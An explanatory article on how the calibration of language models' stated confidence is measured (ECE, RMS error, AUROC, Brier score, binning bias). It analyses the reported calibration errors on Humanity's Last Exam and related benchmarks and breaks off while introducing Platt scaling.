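# Calibration error on frontier-difficulty benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA

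## How calibration is measured when a model states its confidence

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. A weather service is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which it forecast a 70% chance of rain. Researchers test large language models the same way. They ask a model questions with known answers, have it state its confidence in each answer as a percentage, and compare those percentages with how often the answers are correct. Calibration matters because a user who cannot check an answer has little to go on besides the model's stated confidence.

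Many of the most quoted calibration figures come from benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) on which the best models got most questions wrong at release. Two well-known examples are SimpleQA, OpenAI's collection of short factual questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written academic questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Humanity's Last Exam* that every model they tested had a high calibration error, which they took as a sign of hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. Low accuracy alone can also make calibration error large, and choices in the code can increase it to a smaller degree, so how well a high error supports that interpretation depends on what produced it.

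### Stated confidence and the calibration curve

A model's stated confidence is the percentage it gives, when asked, as the chance that its answer is correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, the prompt requires an explanation, then an answer, then "your confidence score between 0% and 100% for your answer", in the wording published by Scale, which built the benchmark with the Center for AI Safety. Phan and colleagues took this set-up from SimpleQA. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) instead had models give a probability for every option of a multiple-choice question, and rescaled the probabilities when they did not add up to 1.

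A confidence obtained this way is generated text, and it tends to be a round number. In one test, Michael and colleagues asked models to predict people's lifespans. Rounded figures made up about 91% of outputs from ordinary chat models and 61% from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. So a model may state one of a few values, such as 90% or 95%, for most questions in a benchmark.

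A calibration curve shows the comparison as a picture. The analyst groups answers with similar stated confidence and plots each group's accuracy against its average confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, and points above it underconfidence. In symbols, with C for the stated confidence, perfect calibration requires

$$P(\text{correct} \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every level } c.$$

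A well-calibrated model's accuracy matches its stated confidence at every confidence level. The public leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, uses a weaker condition, that the model's average confidence is similar to its accuracy. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 90% confidence and gets 10% of them right, and gives the other half at 10% confidence and gets 90% of them right. Its average confidence and overall accuracy are both 50%, but its stated confidence is off by 80 percentage points at both levels.

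### Two ways of averaging the gaps

To turn the curve into one number, the analyst averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Let there be n answers in M groups, with n_m answers in group m, and let conf_m and acc_m be the group's average confidence and its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

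and the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, the figure reported for Humanity's Last Exam, is

$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\bigr)^2}.$$

Take a model that answers 400 questions. It gives 300 answers at 90% confidence, and 75 of them are right. It gives the other 100 at 50%, and 10 of them are right. Its accuracy is 85 out of 400, or 21%, while its mean confidence is 80%. At the 90% level the gap is 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65, and at the 50% level it is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. Hence

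ECE = 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.59

RMS = √(0.75 × 0.65² + 0.25 × 0.40²) = 0.60

When both are computed on the same groups, the RMS error is at least as large as the ECE, because squaring gives large gaps more weight. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, chose the squared version because extremely miscalibrated predictions tend to do more harm in use. Here the two figures are nearly equal, but an RMS error from one paper and an ECE from another are still different quantities.

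Neither formula distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence. A model with 25% stated confidence and 90% accuracy would have the same gap of 0.65 as one with 90% stated confidence and 25% accuracy. Michael and colleagues therefore report overconfidence separately, as mean confidence minus accuracy. In the example it is 0.59, equal to the ECE. The two are always equal when the model is overconfident in every group.

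### What a calibration error of zero leaves out

If the same model gave the same 400 answers but attached 21.25% confidence to each, its average accuracy, there would be one group whose confidence equals its accuracy, and both errors would fall to zero. A user could learn from the stated confidence how accurate the model is on the benchmark as a whole, but couldn't use it to tell good answers from bad ones. *AugMix* (2019), a paper on training image classifiers, similarly notes that a classifier that guesses at random and spreads its probability almost evenly over the options is approximately calibrated.

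Calibration error does not measure discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, whatever its overall level of confidence. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 50% is chance level, and 100% is perfect separation.

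The example has 85 right and 315 wrong answers, which make 26,775 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 6,750 pairs, and the two tie in 17,775. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (6,750 + 8,887.5) / 26,775, or 0.58, a little better than chance. Most pairs tie because the model states only two confidence values, both round numbers, and this alone keeps the AUROC close to 0.5.

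The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence and its outcome, where the outcome y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better, and only a model that gives 100% to all its right answers and 0% to all its wrong ones scores zero. *AugMix* splits the score into the sum of the squared RMS calibration error and a term called refinement, which is the average over confidence levels of accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Refinement is smaller when the confidence levels better separate right answers from wrong ones. For the 400 answers, the squared RMS calibration error is 0.357 and refinement is 0.163, which gives a Brier score of 0.52.

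The table applies all four measures to the same 400 answers, changing only what the model says about them.

| Confidence the model states | ECE | RMS error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 300 answers, 50% on 100 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.520 |
| 21.25% on every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
| 25% on the 300, 10% on the 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.163 |
| 100% on every answer | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.788 |

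ECE and RMS error are the same for the row with 21.25% throughout and the row with 25% and 10%, although only the second helps a user choose between answers. The Brier score is better for the more informative row, but only by 0.004. Nearly all of the improvement from 0.520 comes from lowering confidence overall. On a benchmark where a model is mostly wrong, a much better Brier score is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to give its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, so it makes sense to check the AUROC as well.

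### Low accuracy and the always-certain baseline

The last row of the table is a useful yardstick. A model that says 100% every time has a calibration error of one minus its accuracy, whichever of the two formulas the analyst uses. This is the always-certain baseline, and in the example it is 0.79. (A companion figure, the random baseline, is the error that results from drawing the confidence scores at random between 0% and 100%.)

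The baseline depends on accuracy alone. A model that always says 100% has a calibration error of 0.10 on an easy test where it gets nine in ten questions right, and 0.95 on a hard test where it gets one in twenty right. Because confidence stops at 100%, a model's confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most one minus that accuracy, so a hard benchmark leaves much more room for overconfidence than an easy one. The example model, with its mean confidence of 80%, might look well calibrated on a test where it answered 80% of the questions correctly.

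The model still should have noticed that the questions were unusually hard, and it could have stated 20% confidence. But an error of 0.59 on this test and 0.05 on an easier one does not show that the model became worse at judging itself, because some of the difference would have appeared even if its stated confidence had not changed. When the model is overconfident throughout, an error close to the always-certain baseline does show that it hardly lowered its confidence in response to the difficulty.

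### The estimator behind the Humanity's Last Exam figures

The model in the worked example used only two percentages, so its answers fell into two groups. Real answers have to be sorted into groups, or bins, by some rule, and the result depends somewhat on the rule. Michael and colleagues used ten bins of equal width plus an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence, while Humanity's Last Exam uses a different rule.

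For their RMS error, Phan and colleagues refer to an implementation by Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, and Scale Labs adds that the leaderboard keeps the default settings. *PixMix* is a paper about image classifiers. "Confidence" there means the probability that a network assigns to its top category, a number read from the network's output layer, whereas a language model on Humanity's Last Exam writes its confidence out in words and digits. The formula carries over without change:

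$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\bigl[(P(Y = \hat{Y} \mid C = c) - c)^2\bigr]}$$

Here Ŷ is the model's answer and Y is the correct one. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate the expression with "adaptive binning". *AugMix*, an earlier paper with Hendrycks as first author, describes a version of this method that sorts predictions by confidence and splits them into consecutive bins of 100. The bin edges therefore depend on the model's confidences.

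The independent software library pytorch-ood includes public code for such an estimator in *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*. Its calibration function credits the repository for another Hendrycks project, natural-adv-examples. The function sorts answers from least to most confident and divides them into bins of 100 by default. Any remainder joins the last bin, so 2,550 answers would make 24 bins of 100 and one of 150. For each bin, the function squares the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, then weights the result by the bin's share of all answers. It then takes the square root of the sum.

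The loop that sums the bins stops one bin early, which leaves out the most confident answers. The function still counts those answers in the total it divides by, so the omission can only lower the result. In the 400-answer example, the sum includes three bins of 100 and omits the fourth. If the 90%-confidence answers are equally accurate in each of their bins, the function returns 0.50, while the full formula gives 0.60.

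With 2,500 questions, the omission has a smaller effect because the function includes 24 of the 25 bins. If the gap were 0.80 in every bin, the function would return 0.78. Even in the extreme case, where the missing bin holds 100 wrong answers at full confidence, a returned value of 0.80 would correspond to a full value of 0.82. The effect is much larger on small test sets: with 100 to 199 answers, there is only one bin, so the loop never runs and the function returns zero regardless of the model's answers or stated confidence.

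The library's code does not show whether the leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam contains the same loop, because the library credits a different repository and other versions of the function circulate. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025), a test of whether models stick to facts that a user disputes, prints a function with the same layout and argument names, but it uses bins of 50 and adds up every bin. *TCSAlgBench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows Humanity's Last Exam in scoring confidence on 398 theorem-proving tasks and sets the bin size to 40. Bins of 100 would have given it only three bins. Figures called "RMS calibration error" may therefore differ slightly for reasons unrelated to the models. For errors of the size in the worked example, and a test as long as Humanity's Last Exam, these differences amount to a few points at most.

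### How binning biases the estimate

The calibration error computed from a test set is only an estimate, even when the program counts every bin. Roelofs and colleagues used simulated data to measure the bias of such estimates. They fixed a distribution of confidence scores and a true calibration curve, calculated the true error from the two, then drew many simulated test sets and ran the usual estimators on them. The bias is the average difference between the estimated error and the true error.

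The estimate can err in either direction. Chance pushes it up because a bin of limited size rarely shows exactly its long-run accuracy, and the formula squares the gaps or takes their absolute value, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling. The effect is largest for perfectly calibrated models. Roelofs and colleagues simulated one with test sets of 200 answers and 15 bins of equal width, and the estimator systematically reported large errors where the true error was zero. Likewise, the model that says 21.25% every time would typically score about 0.04 under a rule that makes bins of 100, because its 400 identical confidences fall into four bins whose accuracies differ by chance. Round numbers have the same effect on real benchmarks, where many answers at 90% are spread over several bins in an order unrelated to confidence.

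Wide bins, by contrast, lower the measured error, because opposite errors inside one bin cancel. The model that was right 10% of the time when it stated 90% confidence, and 90% of the time when it stated 10%, would get a perfect score if all its answers went into a single bin. Using more bins reduces this cancellation but adds noise, because each bin holds fewer answers. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the size of the test set, and that bins with equal numbers of answers give less bias than bins of equal width. The adaptive binning in *PixMix* is therefore the better choice for reducing bias.

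The upward bias matters much less when the true error is large. In a bin of 100 answers with a long-run accuracy of 10%, chance adds an average of 0.0009 to the squared gap. A true error of 0.80 is then measured as 0.8006, while a true error of zero is measured as about 0.03.

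## Humanity's Last Exam: how it was built and the calibration errors reported on it

Scale Labs puts the calibration errors first reported on Humanity's Last Exam at more than 80 percentage points, or 0.80 in the notation above. The choice of questions contributed much more to these errors than noise and binning, which explain very little of them. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI kept only questions that leading models of the time had failed, so accuracy started near zero and any model that stayed confident was bound to get a high error.

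### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

Nearly 1,000 subject experts from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries wrote the questions. They competed for $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which appeared in *Nature* a year after the preprint, sets out the rules.

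Each question had to be original and unambiguous, with a short, easily checked answer that a quick web search would not find. One published example asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and about 14% of the questions include an image. Multiple-choice questions with five or more options make up 24% of the exam, and the rest are exact-match questions, for which the model has to supply the answer itself.

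Before an author could submit a question, several models had to try to answer it. Text-only questions went to six models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1, o1-mini and o1-preview, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Questions with an image went to four, because o1-mini and o1-preview took only text. An exact-match question passed if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses.

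The *Nature* paper also states the multiple-choice rule as requiring the models to do worse on average than random guessing, which is 20% with five options. The two versions agree for a text question, where one right answer from six models is 17%, but not for a question with an image, where one from four is 25%. Luck can affect the result under either version. If six models guess blindly among five options, two or more will be right about 34% of the time, and the question will fail the filter although none of them knew the answer, while a question that exactly one model knows can pass.

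Contributors logged more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed on about 13,000 of them, or fewer than one in five. The typical model may not have been able to answer the rest, because one model's correct answer was enough to disqualify an exact-match question. One question may also account for several attempts, because the makers encouraged question writers to alter a question, for example by changing the number of options, when a model reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

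Reviewers with graduate degrees then scored the surviving questions against a rubric and suggested improvements, with one to three reviews per question. About 6,000 candidates remained after this round, and organizers and expert reviewers approved the final selection. According to Scale Labs, the first public version had 2,700 questions, and others were kept in a private set to check whether models do better on the public questions only because they have seen them.

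By April 3, 2025, the public set had 2,500 questions. The benchmark's creators had paid for error reports until March 21 and removed the faulty questions. They also looked for questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, checked each by hand, and dropped those that were easy to look up. They replaced some of the removed questions with others from a backup pool. Reviewers did not have to verify every solution in full, so some wrong answers remained in the answer key.

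Four of the six models used to filter the questions also appear in the results. If these models always gave the same answer to the same question, their accuracy on exact-match questions would be zero, because the filter removed any they answered correctly. Humanity's Last Exam attributes their small positive scores to randomness in the models' output and guessing on multiple-choice questions, and warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The highest score among the four was o1's 8.0%. The filter therefore largely determined these models' accuracy, and so also the calibration error they would have if they always reported 100% confidence, which is above 90%.

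### How the judge records confidence

The exam's prompt asks for a confidence percentage last, so a model states it after working through the problem. The prompt does not indicate that other models had answered the questions incorrectly, attaches no reward or penalty to the percentage, and includes no option to decline.

A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini, then compares the response with the answer key. It extracts the final answer, explains whether it matches the key, gives a verdict of yes or no, and copies the stated confidence. It may accept a numerical answer within a small margin, but it must not try to solve the problem itself. Scale Labs notes that another judge or prompt could give slightly different results in borderline cases.

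The judge is instructed to "Put 100 if there is no confidence score available," so a response that states no confidence is treated as completely certain. The gap between confidence and correctness is then zero if the answer is right and as large as possible if it is wrong. On an exam where most answers are wrong, this default pushes the calibration error up, towards the always-certain baseline.

Scoring refusals as wrong answers at 100% confidence makes little difference to the very high errors of the early models, but it could badly distort a low one. Suppose a model refuses 9% of the questions and the judge follows its instructions, so that each refusal is scored this way. If the model is perfectly calibrated on everything else, its RMS error is about 0.30, because the refusals alone contribute 0.09 to the squared error. Its ECE would be only 0.09. If the model's RMS error on the questions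 it does answer is 0.80, the refusals raise its overall RMS error to just 0.82.

Models do sometimes refuse questions at this rate. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions in an independent test and still scored 53%, the highest result up to then. This test was separate from the run behind Scale's leaderboard. The published tables do not separate the confidences models stated from those the judge filled in, so a reader cannot tell how much the default contributed to any one figure.

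### The published results

The table below gives the accuracy and RMS calibration error of the eight models in the *Nature* paper. The last two columns give the always-certain baseline (100 minus accuracy) and the calibration error as a share of that baseline.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Always-certain baseline (own calculation) | Error as share of baseline (own calculation) |
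|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 89 | 97.3 | 91% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1 | 84 | 95.9 | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6 | 88 | 95.4 | 92% |
| o1 | 8.0 | 83 | 92.0 | 90% |
| DeepSeek R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5 | 73 | 91.5 | 80% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8 | 75 | 92.2 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6 | 72 | 78.4 | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3 | 50 | 74.7 | 67% |

The last three models came out after the exam. The exam's makers list them separately because the models' developers had access to the public questions. Phan and colleagues first summarized the calibration errors as above 70% for all models, but the *Nature* version says "most models" because of GPT-5.

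Gemini 2.5 Pro's raw error is 17 points lower than GPT-4o's, but it also answered many more questions correctly, which left less room for overconfidence. As a share of that room (the last column), its error is 92%, against 91% for GPT-4o. GPT-5 has a similar accuracy to Gemini 2.5 Pro but a much lower share, so its lower error reflects more cautious confidence as well as more correct answers.

Scores have risen a good deal since. In late November 2026 the top entry on Scale Labs' leaderboard had an accuracy of 54.8%. Other entries in Scale's figures for May 1, 2026 include Meta's Muse Spark and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

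| Leaderboard entry, November 2026 | Accuracy (%) | RMS calibration error | Always-certain baseline (own calculation) | Error as share of baseline (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 54.8 | 39 | 45.2 | 86% |
| Second place | 46.5 | 20 | 53.5 | 37% |
| Third place: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 53.6 | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 55.7 | 68% |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 59.4 | 84% |
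| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 63.8 | 74% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 75.6 | 89% |

The second-place entry has by far the lowest calibration error on the leaderboard, but it does not seem to cover the whole exam. Its accuracy of 46.50% doesn't correspond to a whole number of questions out of 2,500, and its margin of ±2.00 points, slightly wider than that of the entry next to it, implies about 2,400 scored answers. Even if all the missing answers had been wrong and given at 100% confidence, the error on the full exam would be about 29 instead of 20, which is roughly half the baseline and still far lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's error.

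Newer models may not get a calibration error figure. Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 is in fourth place with 46.1% but has no calibration error listed. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, an independent ranking, reports accuracy, cost and speed, but not calibration. In August 2026 it put Claude Fable 5 at 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 54.9% on the 2,158 text-only questions, with another Claude model answering those that Fable 5 refused.

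Evaluators are also moving away from the original exam. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists it as a legacy evaluation and uses HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, in its main index. Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* overview page also lists HLE-Diamond, with a top score of 60.6% in October 2026, but gives only accuracies.

### How much of the fall is rising accuracy

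Between GPT-4o and the current first-place entry, calibration error fell 50 points, from 89 to 39, while accuracy rose 52 points. The error would have fallen by nearly as much if stated confidence had stayed equally high and accuracy had risen to half the questions.

Successive models from a single developer show the same pattern. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the error fell from 72 to 51 points, but its share of the baseline rose from 92% to 95%. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro, the error fell from 50 to 38 points and the share barely changed, from 67% to 68%. Anthropic's figures look somewhat better, with the share falling from 81% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 74% for Claude Opus 4.7, though the two models are from different tiers of its range.

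Across the whole leaderboard, the 22 entries with accuracy below 10% have a median error of 81 and a median share of the baseline of 87%. Among the 11 entries above 30% accuracy for which Scale lists an error, the medians are 47 and 74%. If this stronger group had stayed at 87% of its baseline, its median error would have been about 52. By this rough calculation, higher accuracy alone would account for roughly 30 points of the 34-point drop in median error. The rest is a real improvement, but it is small and very uneven across models.

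Entries with similar accuracy on the leaderboard can have very different calibration errors. The second and third entries differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point in accuracy, but their errors are 20 and 51. Lower down, four entries with accuracies between 19.0% and 20.4% have errors of 34, 39, 44 and 65. Similar differences were already present in August 2025, when Scale's leaderboard listed Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an error of 72, directly above an entry with 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34.

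Entries with equal accuracy have the same always-certain baseline. They also share a prompt, a judge, an answer key and almost the same questions. A 31-point gap in calibration error between two of them must therefore come mostly from the confidence recorded for each model. Sampling noise is much too small to explain it. With about 2,500 questions, the 95% margin on accuracy is about two points, and the margin on a calibration error of this size is similar.

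A model's accuracy and RMS calibration error also give an upper limit on its mean confidence. The RMS error is never smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy, so mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus the error, apart from the few points that binning can add or remove. This limit is about 67% for the second-place entry and about 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini's actual mean confidence will be close to 97% if it was about equally overconfident at every confidence level. In that case, its stated confidence would have been almost the same on the half of the exam it got wrong as on the half it got right.

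Expressing the error as a share of the baseline assumes that the error comes from overconfidence, a weakness that will matter more as scores rise. A model that answers 90% of questions correctly and always states 70% confidence has an error of 20 and a baseline of 10, for a share of 200%, even though it is underconfident. This was hardly possible at the accuracies of 2025. But if a model gets half the exam right, some of its error may come from correct answers given at low confidence, and the RMS figure does not show how much.

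### The makers' reading

The *Nature* paper treats low accuracy as a reason to expect low confidence. Most of the models got nearly everything wrong without being unsure of their answers, so the benchmark's makers conclude that they were "failing to recognize when questions exceed their capabilities".

There is a strong case for this reading. A model can have a low calibration error without being able to answer any of the questions. If GPT-4o had stated 10% for every question, its error would have been about 7 instead of 89. That would only have required recognizing the questions as specialist ones of a kind it usually gets wrong, and many of them look specialist. The published examples include a tombstone inscription in Palmyrene script to translate and an advanced mathematics problem about natural transformations between functors of ∞-categories.

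Each model stated its confidence after explaining its answer, so it could also base that confidence on its own attempt. "Humanity's Last Exam" reports that the accuracy of six reasoning models rose with the length of their answers up to about 16,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) and then declined, so a very long attempt was some reason for doubt.

The filter does not refute the makers' argument either. It selected questions against the six models on the panel, which may have raised those models' calibration errors by design. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was not on the panel and got more than a fifth of the questions right, and its calibration error was still within a tenth of the always-certain baseline. Questions that six models get wrong may well mislead a seventh, which could explain part of its overconfidence. It would not explain why other models outside the panel had much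 lower calibration errors on the same questions at the same accuracy, so high confidence on the exam is evidently avoidable. A user who asks a model a hard research question is in much the same position as the exam's makers, but has no answer key to check the response against.

The argument is weaker on whether models "recognize" that a question is too hard, which would mean responding to it differently from a question they can answer. An exam on which a model scores 3% contains almost no questions it can answer, so the exam measures how confident the model is but gives little evidence of whether its confidence changes with difficulty. Testing that would require the same model's confidence on easier questions.

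This objection has little force for the models closest to the baseline, because their confidence could have fallen only a little on these questions. No gap can exceed 1, so a squared gap is never larger than the gap, and GPT-4o's mean gap must have been at least 0.89², or 0.79. Its average confidence on the exam was therefore at least 82%, counting any 100s that the judge filled in. Even if GPT-4o stated 100% on every easy question elsewhere, its confidence was at most 18 points lower on these expert-written questions, while its accuracy fell almost to zero.

 

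GPT-5's average confidence on the exam, by contrast, was at most about 75%. If its confidence is close to 100% on easy questions, then it fell on these harder ones, but not nearly enough to match its accuracy of 25%.

The leading models now get about half the questions right, so the exam could directly test how well they tell their right answers from their wrong ones. The leaderboard gives only accuracy and calibration error, which can be the same for a model that doubts its wrong answers and a model that states moderate confidence throughout. An AUROC would show which of these the second-place entry did to reach its calibration error of 20.

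## OpenAI's o3 and recalibration on Humanity's Last Exam: what a lower error shows

OpenAI's o3 was the first model to score clearly below the very high calibration errors typical on Humanity's Last Exam. In April 2025 its error was 34, compared with 83 for o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined for Scale AI whether the newer models really were better calibrated.

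### Lower confidence, but little relation to accuracy

o1 answered 8.0% of the questions correctly with a mean confidence of 93%, while o3 answered 20.3% correctly with a mean confidence of 55%. Overconfidence therefore fell by about 50 points, of which 38 came from lower confidence and 12 from additional right answers. That sets o3 apart from most of the leaderboard, where rising accuracy accounts for the greater part of the fall in error.

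o1 gave high confidence on most answers, whereas o3's confidence scores covered the scale from 0% to 100% almost evenly. A wide spread helps a user only if the high scores tend to go to the right answers. To check this, Han and colleagues plotted o3's calibration curve with ten bins of equal width. They found no strong visible relationship: o3's accuracy was much the same whether it stated high or low confidence. Their explanation for the lower error is that models get most of this exam wrong, so a model can reduce its error just by stating lower confidence on average.

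The plot does not rule out a weak relationship between confidence and accuracy. If each bin held about 250 answers, its accuracy would have a margin of error of roughly five points. Accuracy could then rise from 15% at the lowest confidence to 25% at the highest without standing out much, and the AUROC would be about 0.55, slightly better than chance.

### The random baseline

Han and colleagues also computed each model's random baseline, keeping its answers and drawing only the confidence scores at random.

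The expected result follows from the accuracy alone. Call the accuracy a, and let the confidence C be uniform between 0 and 1. Because C is random, the answers at any confidence level c are right with the same probability a, so the gap at that level is c − a. Averaging the squared gap over all levels gives

$$\text{RMS}^2 = \int_0^1 (c-a)^2\,dc = \frac{1}{12} + \left(\frac{1}{2}-a\right)^2.$$

The 1/12 is the variance of a uniform random number, and the other term is the squared difference between the mean confidence (50%) and the accuracy. The baseline is 58 for a model that gets every question wrong and falls to its minimum of 29 for one that gets half of them right.

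| Model | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | Calibration error | Random baseline, Scale | Random baseline, formula (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high) | 20.3 | 55 | 34 | 36 | 41 |
| o4-mini (high) | 18.1 | 77 | 57 | 39 | 43 |
| o3-mini (high, text-only questions) | 13.4 | 96 | 80 | 42 | 47 |
| o1 | 8.0 | 93 | 83 | 45 | 51 |

o3 did about as well as random scores would have, and the three other models did much worse. Han and colleagues conclude that o3 was not significantly better than the baseline.

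Scale's baselines are four to six points below the formula. The published binning code explains at least part of this difference, and possibly all of it. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, reports that the official evaluation code uses a squared error and a bin size of 100, which are also the defaults in the pytorch-ood copy. That copy omits the 100 most confident answers, where random scores produce the largest gaps. With 2,500 answers, this omission would lower the formula's baseline to about 39 for o3 and 48 for o1.

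The remaining three points would disappear if a few answers were missing. With 2,490 answers, for example, the last bin would include the remainder and hold 190 answers. Leaving out that bin would give errors of 36 for o3 and 45 for o1, as Scale reports. This explanation is possible but unconfirmed. Scale Labs lists an accuracy of 20.32% beside the error of 34, which is exactly 508 right answers out of 2,500, so any missing answers must have been counted as wrong in the accuracy but left out of the calibration error.

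The models' reported calibration errors are better evidence that Scale's code omitted the last bin. An RMS error computed over all the bins can't be lower than mean confidence minus accuracy. For o1, that difference is 85 points, but the reported error is 83. For o3-mini the figures are 83 and 80, and for o4-mini 59 and 57. Rounding is too small to explain these gaps, but omitting a bin of highly confident, mostly wrong answers would explain them.

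If the same happened to o3, its error over all answers would be between 37 and 41, assuming its most confident answers were no more accurate than the rest. The correction is larger than for o1 because the omitted answers have much larger gaps between confidence and accuracy than o3's average answer. The comparison with the baseline still holds, since Scale presumably computed both figures with the same code.

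o3's error of 34 is also too low for a model whose confidence was almost uniform, with a mean of 55%, and unrelated to accuracy. In that case, the full formula would give an error of about 45, and the code without the last bin would give about 40 to 42. Either o3's scores clustered more than "nearly uniform" suggests, or its accuracy rose somewhat with its confidence, or both. An AUROC would help settle this, but Han and colleagues don't report one.

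The random baseline mainly tests whether a model's overall level of confidence is reasonable, so even beating it would not have shown much. At o3's accuracy, a model that always gave 50% confidence would have an error of 30, better than both o3 and the random scores, although its confidence would carry no information about individual answers. A model can also do worse than the baseline when its confidence is very informative. If it gave 99% to all its right answers and 90% to all its wrong ones, a user could separate them perfectly, but its error at the same accuracy would be about 80.

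Most models still fail even that test. On the November 2026 leaderboard, only the second-place entry is clearly better than random, with an error of 20 against a baseline of 29. The errors of o3 and an entry with 19.2% accuracy are close to their baselines, and all other listed errors are above theirs.

### The same models on easy mathematics

A model could report low confidence on a hard exam because its confidence falls as questions get harder, or because it reports low confidence on everything. Han and colleagues therefore ran the same four models on GSM8K, a set of simple school math problems that the models answer almost perfectly. A well-calibrated model should be close to 100% confident on those problems.

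o1 and o3-mini stated 100% on nearly every problem. Each therefore had a calibration error equal to its always-certain baseline, which was only 4. The habit that gave o1 an error of 83 on Humanity's Last Exam made it look excellent on GSM8K. o4-mini, with 99% mean confidence, had an error of 3.

o3 had the worst calibration of the four. It solved 96.7% of the problems but had a mean confidence of only 84%, and its error was 24. The error is much larger than the 13-point difference between accuracy and mean confidence because o3 gave some answers very low scores, and squaring gives those more weight. Han and colleagues read through the outputs and saw no obvious pattern in when o3 gave a low score.

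Some of o3's caution on the exam was therefore general, but not all of it, since its mean confidence dropped from 84% on GSM8K to 55% on Humanity's Last Exam. o4-mini's dropped by 22 points and o1's by only 7. Accuracy fell much further for all three, by 76 points for o3 and 88 for o1, but o3 responded more to the difficulty of the test than the older models. A model can lower its confidence on a harder test and still be poor at telling which of its answers on that test are right.

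### How much the wording of the prompt matters

To learn why o3 gave low confidence scores, Han and colleagues slightly changed the prompt. They kept the original request for an explanation of the final answer and added a request for an explanation of the confidence score.

o3 ignored the request and still gave no reasons for its confidence. Its scores changed all the same. Those between 0% and 50% disappeared, mean confidence rose from 84% to 90%, and the calibration error on GSM8K fell from 24 to 9. Accuracy stayed the same to within 0.2 points, so almost all of the 15-point improvement came from what o3 said about its answers. The other three models' errors did not change at all.

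This makes it hard to treat 24 or 9 as a fixed property of o3. The paper lists its use of a single fixed prompt as a limitation. It reports results with the new wording only for GSM8K, but they matter for the exam too, because the low confidence scores that hurt o3 on easy problems help it on hard ones. If the new prompt also removed those scores on the exam and left o3's confidence evenly spread between 50% and 100%, its error there would be about 57, the same as o4-mini's. On that assumption, most of o3's advantage over o4-mini would depend on a few words in the prompt.

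Researchers can ask a model each question many times and measure how often it repeats its answer, rather than rely on one stated confidence score. Han and colleagues note that such methods gave better calibration on SimpleQA but used about 100 times as much compute, which they considered too much for difficult reasoning questions.

### Recalibration after the fact

Other researchers leave the model alone and correct its confidence afterwards. Platt scaling, a standard method, converts a confidence p into log-odds, stretches or shrinks them by a factor a, and shifts them by an amount b:

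$$\hat p = \sigma\bigl(a\,\text{logit}(p)+b\bigr),\qquad \text{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

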